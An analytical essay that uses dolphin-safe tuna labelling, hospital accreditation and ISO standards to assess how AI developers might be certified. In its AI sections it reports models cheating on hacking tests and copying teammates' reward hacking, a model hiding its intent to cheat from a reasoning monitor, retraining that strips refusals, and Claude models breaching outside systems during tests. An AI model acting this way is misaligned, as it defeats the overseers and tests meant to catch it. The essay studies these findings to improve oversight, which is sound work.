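Other industries have enough certified organisations for a proper comparison. Most American hospitals pay a private body, usually the Joint Commission, to accredit them, and state inspectors review the others. *Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals* (Lam et al., 2018) compared 3,337 accredited hospitals with 1,063 under state review, using the records of 4.2 million patients aged 65 and over. Among patients admitted for common medical conditions, 10.2% died within 30 days at the accredited hospitals and 10.6% at the others. This difference, one death per 250 patients, did not meet the study's preset threshold for statistical significance. Deaths after surgery were the same in both groups, at 2.4%. Accredited hospitals readmitted slightly fewer medical patients (22.4% against 23.2%), but patients rated the state-reviewed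 hospitals slightly higher.

A patient who chose a hospital because it was accredited would have gained very little. This doesn't mean that inspecting hospitals is useless, because both groups were inspected.

The evidence on ISO 14001, the environmental standard, is more favourable. *Covenants with Weak Swords* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) studied more than 3,000 American industrial sites that the Clean Air Act regulates as major sources of pollution. Certified sites cut their emissions more than uncertified ones. The result held after adjusting for each site's past record and for the possibility that cleaner sites were more likely to join.

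*Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) used a matched sample of nearly 1,000 Californian companies to compare those that adopted ISO 9001, the quality management standard, with those that did not. The adopters were much more likely to stay in business, and their sales and payrolls grew faster. Their injury rates fell slightly, but the total cost of injuries did not.

ISO 9001 is mainly about delivering a consistent product, so it isn't surprising that it did more to increase sales than to reduce injuries. A management standard probably helps most with whatever it makes managers pay attention to. ISO/IEC 42001 makes them pay attention to AI risks in general, so it may do little about any particular risk, such as agents that cheat.

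None of these researchers could assign certificates at random, so some of the benefit may come from the kind of organisation that seeks one. Cihon and colleagues cite research which found that firms with higher revenues tend to implement a standard more thoroughly, because they can afford to. Researchers can adjust for such differences at least roughly when they have data on thousands of sites, but not when they have only nine AI developers to compare.

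### Why test results are weak evidence too

A buyer who looks only at test results, and not at a developer's practices, can miss rare failures. A model that never fails in 1,000 independent trials could still have a true failure rate of about 0.3%. This follows from the statistical rule of three, which says that after *n* trials without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/*n* at 95% confidence. A company whose agents carry out 10,000 tasks a day could therefore see about 30 failures a day from a model that passed every test.

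Repeated runs of one scenario are usually not independent. If a test runs each of 25 scenarios 40 times, and the model always does the same thing within a scenario, the 1,000 runs carry no more information than 25 would, and a clean record is compatible with a failure rate as high as 11%. If all 1,000 runs were independent, that upper limit would be 0.3%. Real models vary somewhat from run to run, so the right limit is between the two. An outcome certificate should therefore give the number of distinct scenarios as well as the number of runs.

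The test situations may also differ from those the customer's agents will meet. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues, 2025) contrasts AI tests with crash tests. If a car protects its passengers at 35 miles an hour, engineers have good reason to expect it to protect them at 20, because the forces are smaller. Nobody has a comparable theory for large neural networks. The paper gives the example of a talking toy that a regulator tests with a list of dangerous and harmless requests. If every dangerous request on the list contains the word "help", the toy could pass by refusing anything with that word, and then comply when a child asks for something dangerous without using it.

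A tester with a random sample of a customer's real tasks could estimate how often a model would fail on similar tasks next week, just as pollsters can learn from a random sample of voters without a theory of why each person votes as they do. Stanovsky and colleagues' conclusion that nobody can currently know whether a benchmark of any size indicates future behaviour therefore seems too strong. But certifiers seldom have such a sample, especially before release, and people find new uses for a model once they have it.

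Small changes to a test can greatly affect the result. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) reports on 22 models that attempted 23 hacking exercises. Cheating, such as searching the internet for a published solution, accounted for 37.1% of the successes. NIST, the US standards agency, had earlier found cheating in only 0.3% of the logs from a hacking benchmark, although that figure covered all logs, not only successes. The sternest warning against cheating reduced the models' tendency to cheat from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more under some warnings. A cheating rate on a certificate means little unless the certificate also gives the instructions the model received.

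Other agents can also affect how often an agent cheats. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents that tested whether cheating spreads. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat. Of those that saw a cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. So even if a tester accurately measures how often single agents cheat, the result could mislead a customer who runs them in teams.

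More trials of the same kind don't help if models behave better when they recognise a test. Similarly, a captain may well fish more carefully with an observer on board. But large boats in the eastern tropical Pacific carry an observer on every trip, so they do no unwatched fishing that could differ from what observers see. AI tests cover only a small, watched sample of a model's behaviour, and nearly all of the model's use comes afterwards.

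The worst failures may never appear in the sample. If a failure happens once in ten million uses, a test of 1,000 runs has a one in 10,000 chance of including it. A service with ten million uses a day would produce it about once a day. By contrast, observers in the tuna fishery watch every dolphin set, so their yearly count of dolphin deaths has no sampling error, though it leaves out deaths that nobody sees.

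AI developers could get closer to that kind of coverage than pre-release tests allow, because their computers can record what agents do. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which Claude models had gained access to outsiders' systems during security tests. The first search covered roughly 141,000 transcripts and found three cases. It missed some transcripts from tests with internet access, and in August the company found a fourth case among them. All four cases came from tests that were supposed to be closed off but were connected to the internet by mistake.

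Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, many of them from tests and training. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The review found the same four cases and no others as serious. A test of a few thousand runs could not have measured anything so rare. But the count is only as reliable as one Claude model's ability to recognise misconduct by another.

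## Finding the harm that the certificate leaves out

An accurate dolphin-safe label can leave out harm in three ways. Boats can sell tuna from dolphin sets to other buyers, crews that give up dolphin sets can switch to a method that kills other animals, and dolphins can die in fisheries that the label's rules barely cover. All three have happened with tuna, and there is evidence of some of them with AI.

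### Tuna for other buyers

According to *Flipper and Charlie*, Chase's column in a San Diego newspaper, American boats had about 85% of the eastern Pacific tuna fleet's capacity in 1960. By 1984 their share was down to 35%, and most of the remaining boats left after the canners' pledge of 1990. In *Comments on Earth Island Institute's Statement on ETP Bycatch & Dolphin-Safe Fishing* (1995), James Joseph, who directed the IATTC and was arguing for the looser label, counted 35 American boats before the pledge and five in 1995. Owners had moved the rest to the western Pacific, laid them up or sold them to foreign companies. Ballance and colleagues report that the fleet making dolphin sets, which still supply most of the purse-seine yellowfin, now comes from nine other countries.

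American boats that moved to a foreign flag no longer had to follow American dolphin rules, so critics blamed the rules for the departures. Sakagawa (1991) tested this claim for the years before the label. The number of large American seiners fell from about 101 in 1979 to 66 in 1988, with Venezuela and Mexico the most common new flags. But the whole industry was in trouble. Shoppers had resisted the price of canned tuna, and canners were buying cheaper foreign fish and closing plants in California, where a new cannery worker earned $6.63 an hour in 1985, compared with $2.94 in American Samoa. More than a fifth of the fleet sat in port for all or part of 1982–1984, and foreign owners with lower costs bought many of the boats.

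Sakagawa concluded that the dolphin rules played a minor part, if any. He worked for the agency that administered them, and Ballance and colleagues think the stricter rules of 1981 did contribute. Still, the idle boats and the wage gap are strong evidence for his conclusion. When a company leaves a regulated market, observers should check what else changed before blaming the regulation.

The departure of the American boats reduced the number of dolphin sets for a while. Joseph reports that the yearly average was 27% lower in 1991–1994 than in 1986–1989. But if each set had stayed as deadly as in 1986, a cut of that size would have reduced deaths only from 133,000 a year to about 97,000. Other fleets also kept using the method. Earth Island Institute, using the tuna commission's data, reports 7,759 dolphin sets in 1974, when most of the boats making them were American. In 2010 there were 11,645.

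New buyers took the fish fairly quickly. Chase reports that Americans ate about 85% of the eastern Pacific's yellowfin in 1975 and less than 10% by the end of 1992. Over the same period, Mexico's consumption rose from about 20,000 tons to about 100,000, and demand in the other fishing nations grew at a similar rate.

Joseph thought this left the campaigners with a problem, because they had already closed the market and had little else to threaten with. He was partly right. Foreign governments kept bargaining to get back into the American market because buyers there still paid the best prices. But by the mid-1990s many boats had other customers, so a threat to stop buying from them had less effect.

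### The catch around floating objects

Crews that stop setting nets around dolphins can set them around floating logs instead. Tuna and many other animals gather around almost anything that floats, and fishermen also put out rafts, called fish aggregating devices, to attract them. A net around a log catches all the animals gathered there, including sharks, turtles and young tuna. A herd of dolphins and tuna moves fast, so slower animals fall behind before the net closes. Martin Hall's *An ecological view of the tuna-dolphin problem* (1998) gives this as the likely reason that dolphin sets catch so little else. Hall, who ran the commission's dolphin programme, put discarded tuna at 20–25% of the catch in log sets and under 1% in dolphin sets.

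Using data from 1993, Joseph listed the animals that would have died for every dolphin killed in dolphin sets if crews had caught the same amount of tuna in log sets. *Dolphin safe tuna conservation success story or ecological disaster*, a Southern Fried Science blog post, gives a different version of this comparison and credits it to the Environmental Justice Foundation. The post lists Hall's paper among its sources.

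| Killed in log sets for each dolphin spared | Joseph | Southern Fried Science |
|---|---|---|
| Small or discarded tuna | 19,542 | 25,824 |
| Mahi-mahi | 138 | 382 |
| Wahoo | 56 | 188 |
| Sharks and rays | 25 | 27 |
| Billfish | 1 | 1 |
| Sea turtles | 0.07 | 0.06 |

These ratios depend heavily on how many dolphins die in dolphin sets. Crews cut the deaths per set by 96% between 1986 and the mid-1990s, so at the 1986 rate Joseph's figure of 25 sharks and rays per dolphin spared would have been about one. As crews get better at releasing dolphins, log fishing looks worse by comparison, even if it hasn't changed. The ratios also count only the dolphins that observers saw die. If the herd also loses calves because of the chase, fewer sharks die for each dolphin spared.

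Gerrodette, Olson and colleagues (2012) raised another objection in *Ecological Metrics of Biomass Removed by Three Methods of Purse-Seine Fishing*. Earlier comparisons had counted discarded animals without regard to size, so a small fish counted as much as a shark, and discards were under 5% of what the fishery removed from the sea. Gerrodette's team compared the whole catch by weight for 1993–2008. An average dolphin set removed 17 tonnes, of which 0.3%, or about 50 kg, was bycatch (animals the crew was not fishing for). An average floating-object set removed 41 tonnes, of which 3.8%, or about 1.6 tonnes, was bycatch, some 30 times as much per set and 13 times as much per tonne caught. Floating-object sets are clearly worse for other species, but the thousandfold differences in the earlier comparisons came from counting animals instead of weighing them.

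It is less clear whether the label caused much of this. Southern Fried Science argues that crews turned to floating objects once dolphin sets were off limits, and calls the push for dolphin-safe tuna a mistake with "disastrous consequences". Joseph's figures don't support that claim for the eastern Pacific in the early 1990s. Log sets there rose by only 4%, because the foreign fleets mostly went on fishing as before. His exchange rate describes what would happen if those fleets switched to log sets. The American boats that moved to the western Pacific did make log sets there, with a similar bycatch, but part of the fleet had moved in the early 1980s for reasons unrelated to dolphins.

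A defender can answer that the label was never a promise of sustainable fishing, and the wording of the Act supports this, since it concerns only dolphins. In its exchange with Joseph, Earth Island Institute went further, arguing that no data showed bycatch depleting any species except dolphins, which breed slowly, while most fish breed fast. Joseph replied that silky sharks take seven to nine years to mature and sea turtles 20 to 25, and that hardly anyone knew the state of the shark populations. Joseph's argument was stronger, because Earth Island was treating missing data on sharks as a reason not to worry, and it had gone to court to stop the government from doing the same with dolphins.

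Not every substitute is harmful. Miller, Nadheeh and colleagues put observers on boats where the crew catches tuna one at a time with a rod (*Bycatch in the Maldivian pole-and-line tuna fishery*, 2017). Over 106 days the boats landed 147 tonnes of tuna and less than one tonne of anything else, and caught no marine mammals. That tuna and tuna netted around a floating log can carry the same dolphin-safe mark, so a shopper who also cares about sharks needs a second label to tell them apart.

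### Dolphins in Indian Ocean gillnets

A gillnet is a wall of mesh that hangs in the water and entangles fish that swim into it. Dolphins get entangled too, and drown. Since nobody sets a gillnet around dolphins on purpose, a rule against doing so doesn't prevent these deaths. *Cetacean bycatch in Indian Ocean tuna gillnet fisheries* (Anderson, Herrera and colleagues, 2020) estimates that tuna gillnets in that ocean catch about 80,000 dolphins and other small cetaceans a year. By comparison, observers in the eastern Pacific recorded 942 dolphin deaths in 2025.

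There are no reliable figures for how much net the boats put out, so the team used the tuna catch as a stand-in for fishing effort. They calculated the number of dolphins caught per 1,000 tonnes of tuna in each of ten sampling programmes from Australia, Sri Lanka, India and Pakistan, dating from 1981 to 2016. Then they fitted a curve to the rate over time and multiplied the rate by the tuna catch for the whole ocean. The rate fell from over 400 in the 1980s to about 150 to 200 in the latest programmes. The team suspects it fell because there are fewer dolphins left to catch.

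The estimates of dolphin bycatch rest on very small samples. In Pakistan in 2013, four observers on four boats recorded 86 dolphins, or about 21 per boat, which scales to about 12,000 for the fleet of 560 boats. One Indian estimate is based on 44 dolphins at three landing sites. Iran and Indonesia together land half of the gillnet tuna, and neither has monitored dolphin bycatch nationally. Iranian skippers' official logbooks record no dolphins, while Anderson and colleagues' method gives an estimate of about 30,000 a year.

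They put the total somewhere between 40,000 and 120,000, after allowing roughly for errors in the dolphin counts, the tuna catches and the assumed link between the two. They stress that this range is not a statistical confidence interval. The title of Mongabay-India's *Study suggests tuna gillnet fisheries deadly for dolphins but evidence unconvincing* (2020) shows how some people received the estimate. Sonne, Lam and colleagues (2024), in *A global meta-analysis of gillnet bycatch of toothed whales*, estimated only about 50,000 a year for all gillnets worldwide. But their total is probably too low, because they added up the figures they could find for 22 species and subspecies, and some of those figures covered a single region.

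The exact number isn't very reliable, but the order of magnitude seems about right. Even 40,000 would be more than 40 times the recorded toll in the eastern Pacific, and the estimate leaves out dolphins that crews threw back dead.

Anderson and colleagues don't estimate how much of this tuna could end up in dolphin-safe cans. Gillnets land about a third of the Indian Ocean's tuna, which sets an upper limit, and many of the fishing families are poor and depend on the catch for food as well as income. The US label also excludes tuna caught with large-scale driftnets, which the UN's moratorium on high-seas driftnetting defines as nets longer than 2.5 km. Pakistan's tuna gillnets are 3 to 17 km long, so their catch should not qualify. Tuna from shorter nets is more likely to get the label. Joseph complained in 1995 that tuna from coastal gillnets could carry it although nobody monitored the boats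 at sea. Earth Island's own standard rules out drift gillnets only "in most cases", according to the International Marine Mammal Project's *Tuna RFMOs, Marine Mammal Bycatch, and the Legacy of the Dolphin Safe*. The share that gets through is probably small, and most of these dolphins are killed in catching tuna that is never labeled dolphin-safe.

The United States also has the Marine Mammal Protection Act, which covers whole fisheries whether or not the seller makes any claim about dolphins. It bars imports of fish caught in ways that kill more marine mammals than American standards allow. For Pacific tuna, Sakagawa notes, a foreign fleet's kill rate could be at most 1.25 times the American rate by 1990. For other seafood, the government put off enforcement for years. In 2025 NOAA Fisheries refused approval to about 240 fisheries in 46 countries, with an import ban due from 1 January 2026.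 Countries can reapply, so importers need the agency's current list. A fishery that loses the American market can still sell elsewhere, as the Mexican tuna fleet did.

### Uncertified, altered and unreleased AI models

The evidence for AI is thinner. Some developers stay outside voluntary schemes, as Meta did when it refused to sign the European code of practice, and developers with poor practice grades can have many users and badly behaved models. Both points are documented. We can only infer from the tuna trade that customers would move to such developers because certified models cost more or refuse more requests. This is plausible, but it needs sales figures to support it, given how wrong the simple story about reflagging turned out to be.

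Open-weight models widen this gap. Their developers publish the trained parameters, so anyone can download a model, run it privately and retrain it. People have repeatedly shown that a little retraining can remove a model's refusals. A certificate for the original would remain accurate while altered copies did things the original would not, and the developer cannot recall those copies.

Buying certified AI also differs from buying dolphin-safe tuna. Someone who buys only dolphin-safe tuna has at least stopped paying for fishing that sets nets around dolphins. A hospital that buys only certified AI can still be attacked by someone using an uncertified model, so its purchasing policy protects it from its own supplier's failures and little else.

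Good experimental evidence shows that a safeguard can reduce one risk and raise another. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Bowen Baker, Joost Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a model in training whenever its written reasoning showed an intention to cheat on coding tasks. Under strong pressure of this kind, the model kept cheating but stopped writing down that it meant to. A certificate that required developers to eliminate visible bad intentions could therefore reward them for making cheating harder to detect. It is unknown whether any certificate has had this effect. A certifier could guard against it by measuring cheating separately from the reasoning, much as Gerrodette and colleagues weighed the whole catch and not only the discards.

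Models that a company uses only internally are perhaps the most serious omission. Many practices that a method certificate might require, such as outside testing, are due before release, so they would not apply to a model that the company never releases.

In Anthropic's records, the four cases in which Claude models got into outsiders' systems all happened during tests, with no customer involved. These cases show that a model can harm outsiders without anybody buying it, but serious harm from a company's everyday internal use is still an inference. California's SB 53 requires large developers to address catastrophic risks from internal use in their safety frameworks, but an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate whose scope lists only commercial products may not cover models used only inside the company.

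A certifier could close much of this gap by starting a developer's duties as soon as a model reaches a stated level of capability or enters internal use, and by requiring a list of every such model, released or not. The AIDCP's observers already follow this principle by counting dead dolphins on every trip by a large seiner, wherever the tuna is sold.

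## Checking who saw the method followed at sea

In most tuna fisheries, the captain is the only person who has to vouch that no dolphin died in the net. The large purse seiners of the eastern tropical Pacific are the main exception, because an observer sails on every trip. Mexico and the United States argued for ten years over whether that difference was fair.

### One can, from the net to the shelf

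Suppose a large Ecuadorian seiner catches yellowfin around a floating log in the eastern tropical Pacific, and an American cannery buys the frozen fish. The observer is the first to vouch for the haul, on a tracking form. Each trip has two forms, one for hauls in which no dolphin died or was seriously injured and one for all others. The eCFR sets out the procedure for American boats, which follows the AIDCP's international scheme. After each haul the observer notes the date, species, estimated tonnage and the storage well holding the fish. The ship's engineer initials the entry, and at the end of the trip the captain and the observer sign both forms.

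The crew chooses which well the fish go into, but the observer decides whether that well is dolphin-safe. If fish from a haul with a dead dolphin go into a dolphin-safe well, all the fish in it lose that status, including those from earlier hauls.

These forms only sort hauls by dolphin deaths and injuries, but under the US label, setting a net on dolphins even once disqualifies the whole trip. An official from an AIDCP member country therefore has to sign a further certificate, which lists the numbers of the tracking forms and confirms that an approved observer was aboard throughout the trip and that the catch met the label's conditions. NOAA Fisheries' *Resources for Fishing Vessel Captains* warns that a company can't issue this certificate itself.

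The importer attaches the certificate to a Fisheries Certificate of Origin, a form declaring whether the shipment is dolphin-safe, and files both with US customs. Each month, the cannery reports which tuna it received and which boat and trip it came from. The cannery has to keep dolphin-safe fish apart from other fish at every stage, using separate cookers and conveyor belts, and officials may inspect without warning.

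| Step | Large purse seiner, eastern tropical Pacific | Most other fisheries |
|---|---|---|
| Haul | Observer and captain | Captain |
| Storage | Observer decides each well's status | Captain decides |
| Unloading | Handlers keep the two kinds of tuna apart; American boats give officials 48 hours' notice | Handlers keep the two kinds apart |
| Import | Government official certifies the trip; importer files the form | Importer files the form with the captain's statement |
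| Cannery | Cannery reports monthly; officials may inspect | The same |
| Shop | Officials trace a few products back | The same |

All the later steps depend on the record made at sea. If a dolphin died and nobody recorded it, even a careful cannery will wrongly keep the tuna classed as dolphin-safe through canning.

### What the captain signs

Outside the large-seiner fishery, the captain's statement takes the place of the government certificate. In it, he declares that the crew did not intentionally use any gear on dolphins during the trip, that no dolphin died or suffered serious injury in the hauls that produced the tuna, and that he has completed NOAA's training course. The course is a ten-page document that captains can read online without registering, and they receive no certificate for completing it, so the captain's signed statement is the only evidence that he took it.

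Some of these boats carry observers. If NOAA has approved the observer programme, the observer or a government representative also has to sign. But when NOAA introduced this rule, it acknowledged that many existing programmes gave little attention to marine mammals. An observer aboard to record tuna catches may not be trained to recognise a seriously injured dolphin.

A captain can lose a lot by reporting honestly. If he reports an accidental dolphin death, he loses the label for that haul, and if he admits to setting his net around dolphins, he loses it for the whole trip. According to NOAA's *Enhanced Document Requirements To Support Use of the Dolphin Safe Label* (2013), almost all tuna sold in the United States carries a dolphin-safe label, and some people who commented on the rule feared that tuna without one would be worth little or nothing. NOAA answered that shops across the country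 do sell unlabeled tuna, so an honest captain probably loses only part of the fish's value.

A captain who lies is unlikely to be caught, because the only other witnesses may be his crew. The tuna regulations set a penalty of up to $100,000 for a knowingly false statement, but only for statements about large seiners in the eastern tropical Pacific, which already carry observers. General laws against false statements may apply to other captains, but a prosecutor would still need evidence of what happened at sea.

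Several people told NOAA in 2013 that nobody could verify a captain's statement about his own boat. NOAA replied that the Act requires these statements, and that observers, record-keeping and inspections back them up. When another commenter asked for independent certification, NOAA replied that the Act does not specifically require it. These answers settle whether NOAA followed the law, but they give little reason to trust the statements, because an inspector who traces a can back to a boat still can't tell what came up in the net.

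A better defence is that captains in many fisheries seldom have anything to hide. If a dolphin died in one haul out of 1,000 and every captain lied about it, the statement "no dolphin died" would still be true of 99.9% of hauls. Putting an observer on every boat would correct very few labels, and the money would probably save more dolphins if spent elsewhere.

This defence only works if someone other than the captains has established that deaths are rare. Captains' own records can't establish this, as the dolphin-free logbooks of Iran's gillnet captains show. In 2013 NOAA wrote that it had no credible reports of regular and significant dolphin deaths in any other tuna fishery. In September 2016 it found regular and significant deaths in the gillnet fisheries of ten countries, including Iran, India and Pakistan. Tuna from those fisheries now needs an observer's statement as well as the captain's.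 According to NOAA's *Supporting Statement*, a 2025 filing about the programme's paperwork, the agency has not accepted any observer programme there, so this tuna can't currently qualify for the label.

### What officials can check afterwards

About 600 importers filed some 15,000 certificates of origin in 2024, according to the same filing. Two federal employees and two contractors regularly handle this paperwork along with the canneries' reports. The programme also buys tuna in shops and asks the importer, distributor or canner for documents tracing it to its origin. NOAA puts the average at about six samples a year, though NOAA Fisheries' *Program Verification Components* describes these spot checks as regular. Officials also occasionally visit canneries, of which there are only 12, three of them large, to examine their records.

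Six samples are too few to measure how common mislabelling is. If 1% of products labelled dolphin-safe were mislabelled, six random purchases would have about a 6% chance of including one. If 10% were, the chance would be 47%. Officials can raise these chances by choosing suspicious products, but the results would then be even less representative of the market.

The spot checks sometimes lead to large cases. NOAA Fisheries (2026) announced penalties against two importers of yellowfin that Mexican seiners had caught in the eastern tropical Pacific. One, a distribution company, had imported 74 shipments with a false dolphin-safe logo over 11 months, totalling 2.2 million pounds. Officials intercepted another 46,080 cans on their way in. The other, a nationwide retailer, had imported 29 shipments totalling 1.2 million pounds.

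The penalties came to $222,902, or less than seven cents a pound. The violations cost the importers more than the fines, because they also had to take the tuna off sale and gave it to charity. In another case, a grocery chain paid a $12,516 penalty for about 1,100 pounds of jarred tuna from a Nicaraguan boat, or more than $11 a pound (NOAA Fisheries, 2025). Nicaragua was under an embargo, so that tuna should not have entered the United States with any label.

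Mexican yellowfin may enter the United States without a dolphin-safe logo. A customs bulletin from the Cargo Systems Messaging Service lists Mexico among the countries with clearance until March 2027. The retailer's tuna had no dolphin-safe certification, yet its cans carried a logo. Customs had presumably received a form for each shipment, but even a correct form doesn't prevent a false logo on the can. It took shop checks to compare the cans with the forms.

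Document checks could not have caught a captain who threw a dead dolphin overboard and signed the usual statement, because his statement, the importer's form and the label on the can would all match. NOAA could go years without finding such a case, and that would be very weak evidence that none had occurred.

### Mexico's complaint about unequal proof

Mexico took the United States to the World Trade Organization (WTO) over the label in 2008. Mexico's large seiners carried an observer on every trip, while seiners in other oceans needed only the captain's word to get the label. Mexico could fairly ask why the label excluded the main product of the most closely watched tuna fishery.

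The WTO's Appellate Body, which hears appeals from its panels, ruled for Mexico in 2012, finding that the conditions for using the label did not reflect the risks to dolphins in different oceans. It didn't order the United States to accept dolphin sets, and it rejected the idea that the AIDCP's definition was an international standard that American law should follow. WTO members adopted the ruling on 13 June 2012, and the two governments agreed to give the United States 13 months to comply.

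The United States made the label harder for everyone else to get, though it could have made it easier for Mexico instead. NOAA's 2013 rule, published four days before the deadline, extended the condition about dolphin deaths and serious injuries to tuna fisheries worldwide. Captains outside the large-seiner fishery had to sign a statement that they had met this condition and store any tuna that failed it apart from the rest.

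Mexico argued that this was still not enough. In April 2015 a compliance panel accepted the ban on dolphin sets but objected to requiring different proof from different fisheries, partly because captains elsewhere had no training for what they were certifying. That November the Appellate Body rejected much of the panel's reasoning because the panel had looked at the rules one at a time without asking whether the differences between them matched differences in risk. It then did that analysis itself and ruled against the United States again. One problem was that NOAA could not require observers in a purse-seine fishery, even one that regularly killed dolphins, unless tuna and dolphins regularly swam together there.

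In March 2016 Mexico asked for permission to retaliate against $472.3 million of American trade a year. Later that month NOAA's *Enhanced Document Requirements and Captain Training Requirements* (2016) changed the American rules again and closed the gap. Either regular dolphin deaths or a regular association between tuna and dolphins could now lead to an observer requirement, whatever the gear. It also introduced the captains' course and required importers and processors to keep two years of records on everyone who had handled the fish.

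On 25 April 2017, a WTO arbitrator set the amount of retaliation at $163.23 million a year. WTO's *United States* (2017) derives this figure from a model of demand for canned tuna. The award measured the harm from the 2013 rules, which the United States had already replaced with the 2016 rules. Panels examined the 2016 rules separately and approved them in October 2017, and the Appellate Body agreed on 14 December 2018. WTO's *Dispute Settlement Reports 2019* records that WTO members adopted that final ruling, which favored the United States, on 11 January 2019.

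### Matching the checks to the risk

The final ruling depended on what the WTO calls calibration, which the Appellate Body's report, WTO's *United States* (2018), describes in two steps. A panel first compares the risks to dolphins from different fishing methods in different parts of the ocean. It then asks whether the differences in the label's conditions are proportionate to those risks. Under this test, the United States may require an observer where boats systematically chase dolphins and accept a captain's statement where they don't.

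The result depends on how one measures risk. The panels mainly used harm per set. Mexico wanted them to also consider total deaths and the effect on each dolphin population, and to treat weak oversight as a risk in itself. The WTO rejected all three requests, holding that the relevant risk was harm to individual dolphins and that Mexico had not shown that weak oversight led to more harm.

Harm per set is a sensible way to decide which boats most need an observer, but total deaths are a better measure of the harm to dolphins. A fishery that kills one dolphin in every 1,000 sets and makes two million sets a year kills 2,000 dolphins a year, twice the recorded toll in the eastern Pacific. A regulator who looked only at the rate would still send the observers to the eastern Pacific, where fewer dolphins die.

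The Appellate Body also held that trade law did not require the United States to match its checks to the risk of inaccurate labels. Inaccurate labels are the main risk for a shopper. Someone designing checks for shoppers would also have to consider how much the witness gains by lying and whether anybody else could find out. The American victory means that the 2016 rules don't discriminate unfairly against Mexico, but it doesn't establish that captains' statements are true.

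### When the observer gets it wrong

Observers on the large seiners cost $1.6 million a year, which is far less than one dolphin survey and works out to roughly $1,500 a trip. That is cheap for an independent witness, but the observer lives for weeks on a boat whose crew may not want dolphin deaths recorded.

In Hakai Magazine's *In Graphic Detail*, Lisa Ballance, the marine mammal ecologist who led the 2021 history of the fishery, says there are indications that some observers under-report, but the article gives no figures. The International Dolphin Conservation Program's *Meeting Report* (2025) describes two cases. On one trip in 2024, an observer failed to report a high number of dolphin deaths properly. In the other case, an observer may have been harassed, and the country whose flag the boat flew had not replied to the inquiry.

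The AIDCP's review panel, where governments sit with industry and environmental representatives, could only refer the unreported deaths to the country concerned and recommend an investigation. The secretariat had also received information about possible violations on 177 trips since the previous meeting two months earlier. The minutes don't break these down, so some may be minor, and few may involve dolphin deaths. The large number is a mildly reassuring sign that possible violations were being reported, but it also gives some reason to doubt that the fleet was following the rules.

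The panel's figures also allow a crude statistical check. By mid-October 2025, the 95 boats in its tally had made 9,449 dolphin sets, or about 100 each. In 2024, about one dolphin set in 25 killed at least one dolphin. At that rate, a boat making 100 sets would have just under a 2% chance (0.96¹⁰⁰) of killing no dolphins. If every boat made 100 sets, we would expect one or two of the 95 to have no deaths, but 28 had none recorded.

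This does not prove that observers are hiding deaths, because some of the 28 boats may have made very few dolphin sets, and some captains are much better than others at releasing dolphins. An analyst with the full records could adjust for the number of sets and compare the same captain's results under different observers. If dolphin deaths were reported on a captain's trips except when one particular observer was aboard, his skill would be unlikely to explain the difference.

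The yearly limits give most captains little reason to hide dolphin deaths. By mid-October 2025, all but five boats had used less than half of the usual limit. The AIDCP label gives captains a stronger reason to hide them, because a single observed death disqualifies the haul.

Under-reporting could make many individual labels wrong without changing the conclusion that dolphin deaths have fallen sharply since 1986. If observers had missed half of all visible deaths in 2025, the true number would be about 1,900, still 1.4% of the 1986 estimate.

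### Earth Island's own monitors

Earth Island Institute also runs a private monitoring programme. Phillips and Palmer write in *Q&A* that its staff inspect boats, storage sites and canneries, and check companies' tuna purchases. They say the programme tracks more than 800 companies that comply with its policy, covering over 95% of the world's canned tuna market. The programme also asks companies to ban shark finning on their boats and to release sharks and turtles.

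This monitoring covers parts of the trade that American officials rarely see. A cannery's purchase records should show whether it bought fish from a fleet known for dolphin sets, and an inspector who knows the boats could spot a suspicious supplier. Like NOAA, the inspectors have difficulty detecting accidental deaths, because they arrive after the haul. Phillips and Palmer nevertheless call it "very clear" that American companies don't buy or sell tuna caught by killing dolphins. Their evidence seems good enough to support that claim about deliberate chases, but not about every haul by every supplier.

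They don't give the number of inspections, the failure rate or the source of the programme's money. The source of the money matters because a monitor paid by the companies it checks has a reason not to lose them. Earth Island also has a reputation at stake, since it has campaigned for the label for decades and would find it awkward to report that the label was failing. But a scandal would hurt Earth Island more than it would hurt an ordinary auditor, which gives it a reason to be strict.

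When people call the label a hoax, Phillips and Palmer reply that the Mexican tuna industry and others who still kill dolphins lead most of the criticism. That may be true, and a buyer should allow for the critics' interests too, but it doesn't answer the question about money. A company that relies on Earth Island's approval should ask who pays for the inspections, how many there were last year, and how many suppliers failed.

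## Checking who saw the method followed inside an AI developer

Buyers of AI products mostly have to take the developer's word for how it trained and tested its models. From August to October 2026, however, the developer Anthropic let a small team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, study its internal data and question its staff. METR published its conclusions in November, but Anthropic had removed most of the evidence that the team found most informative.

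### From the company's word to its logs

Suppose a developer releases a model on 1 June and announces that, before the release, it tested whether the model could help someone make biological weapons. The announcement is the weakest evidence that the testing happened. It puts the company on record, and a regulator may be able to punish a false statement, but otherwise it is about as strong as a tuna captain's statement about his own nets. It may be weaker, because the captain was present when the net came up and the person making the announcement may not have been present for the tests.

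The developer might also give an assessor a test report dated 20 May, with the questions and the model's scores. The assessor can use it to judge whether the tests were suitable and whether the scores support the conclusion. In May, METR (2026) concluded that the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, the report cited a survey on the use of Anthropic's models, and METR thought the sample size and framing made it weak evidence about the overall risk.

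However, documents that the developer selects can't show what it left out. Suppose it skipped the tests on three of its last 30 model versions. An assessor who picks five versions at random and asks for their test records has about a 43% chance of catching at least one of the three. If the developer picks the five, it can leave out all three.

Interviews can bring out things that nobody wrote down. An engineer might mention that the tests used an earlier version of the model, or that managers had set the release date before seeing the results. But staff often know only their own part of the work, and they may hold back to protect their jobs. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR used internal documents, written answers and interviews. It acknowledged at the time that its methods would not hold up against a developer trying to game the review.

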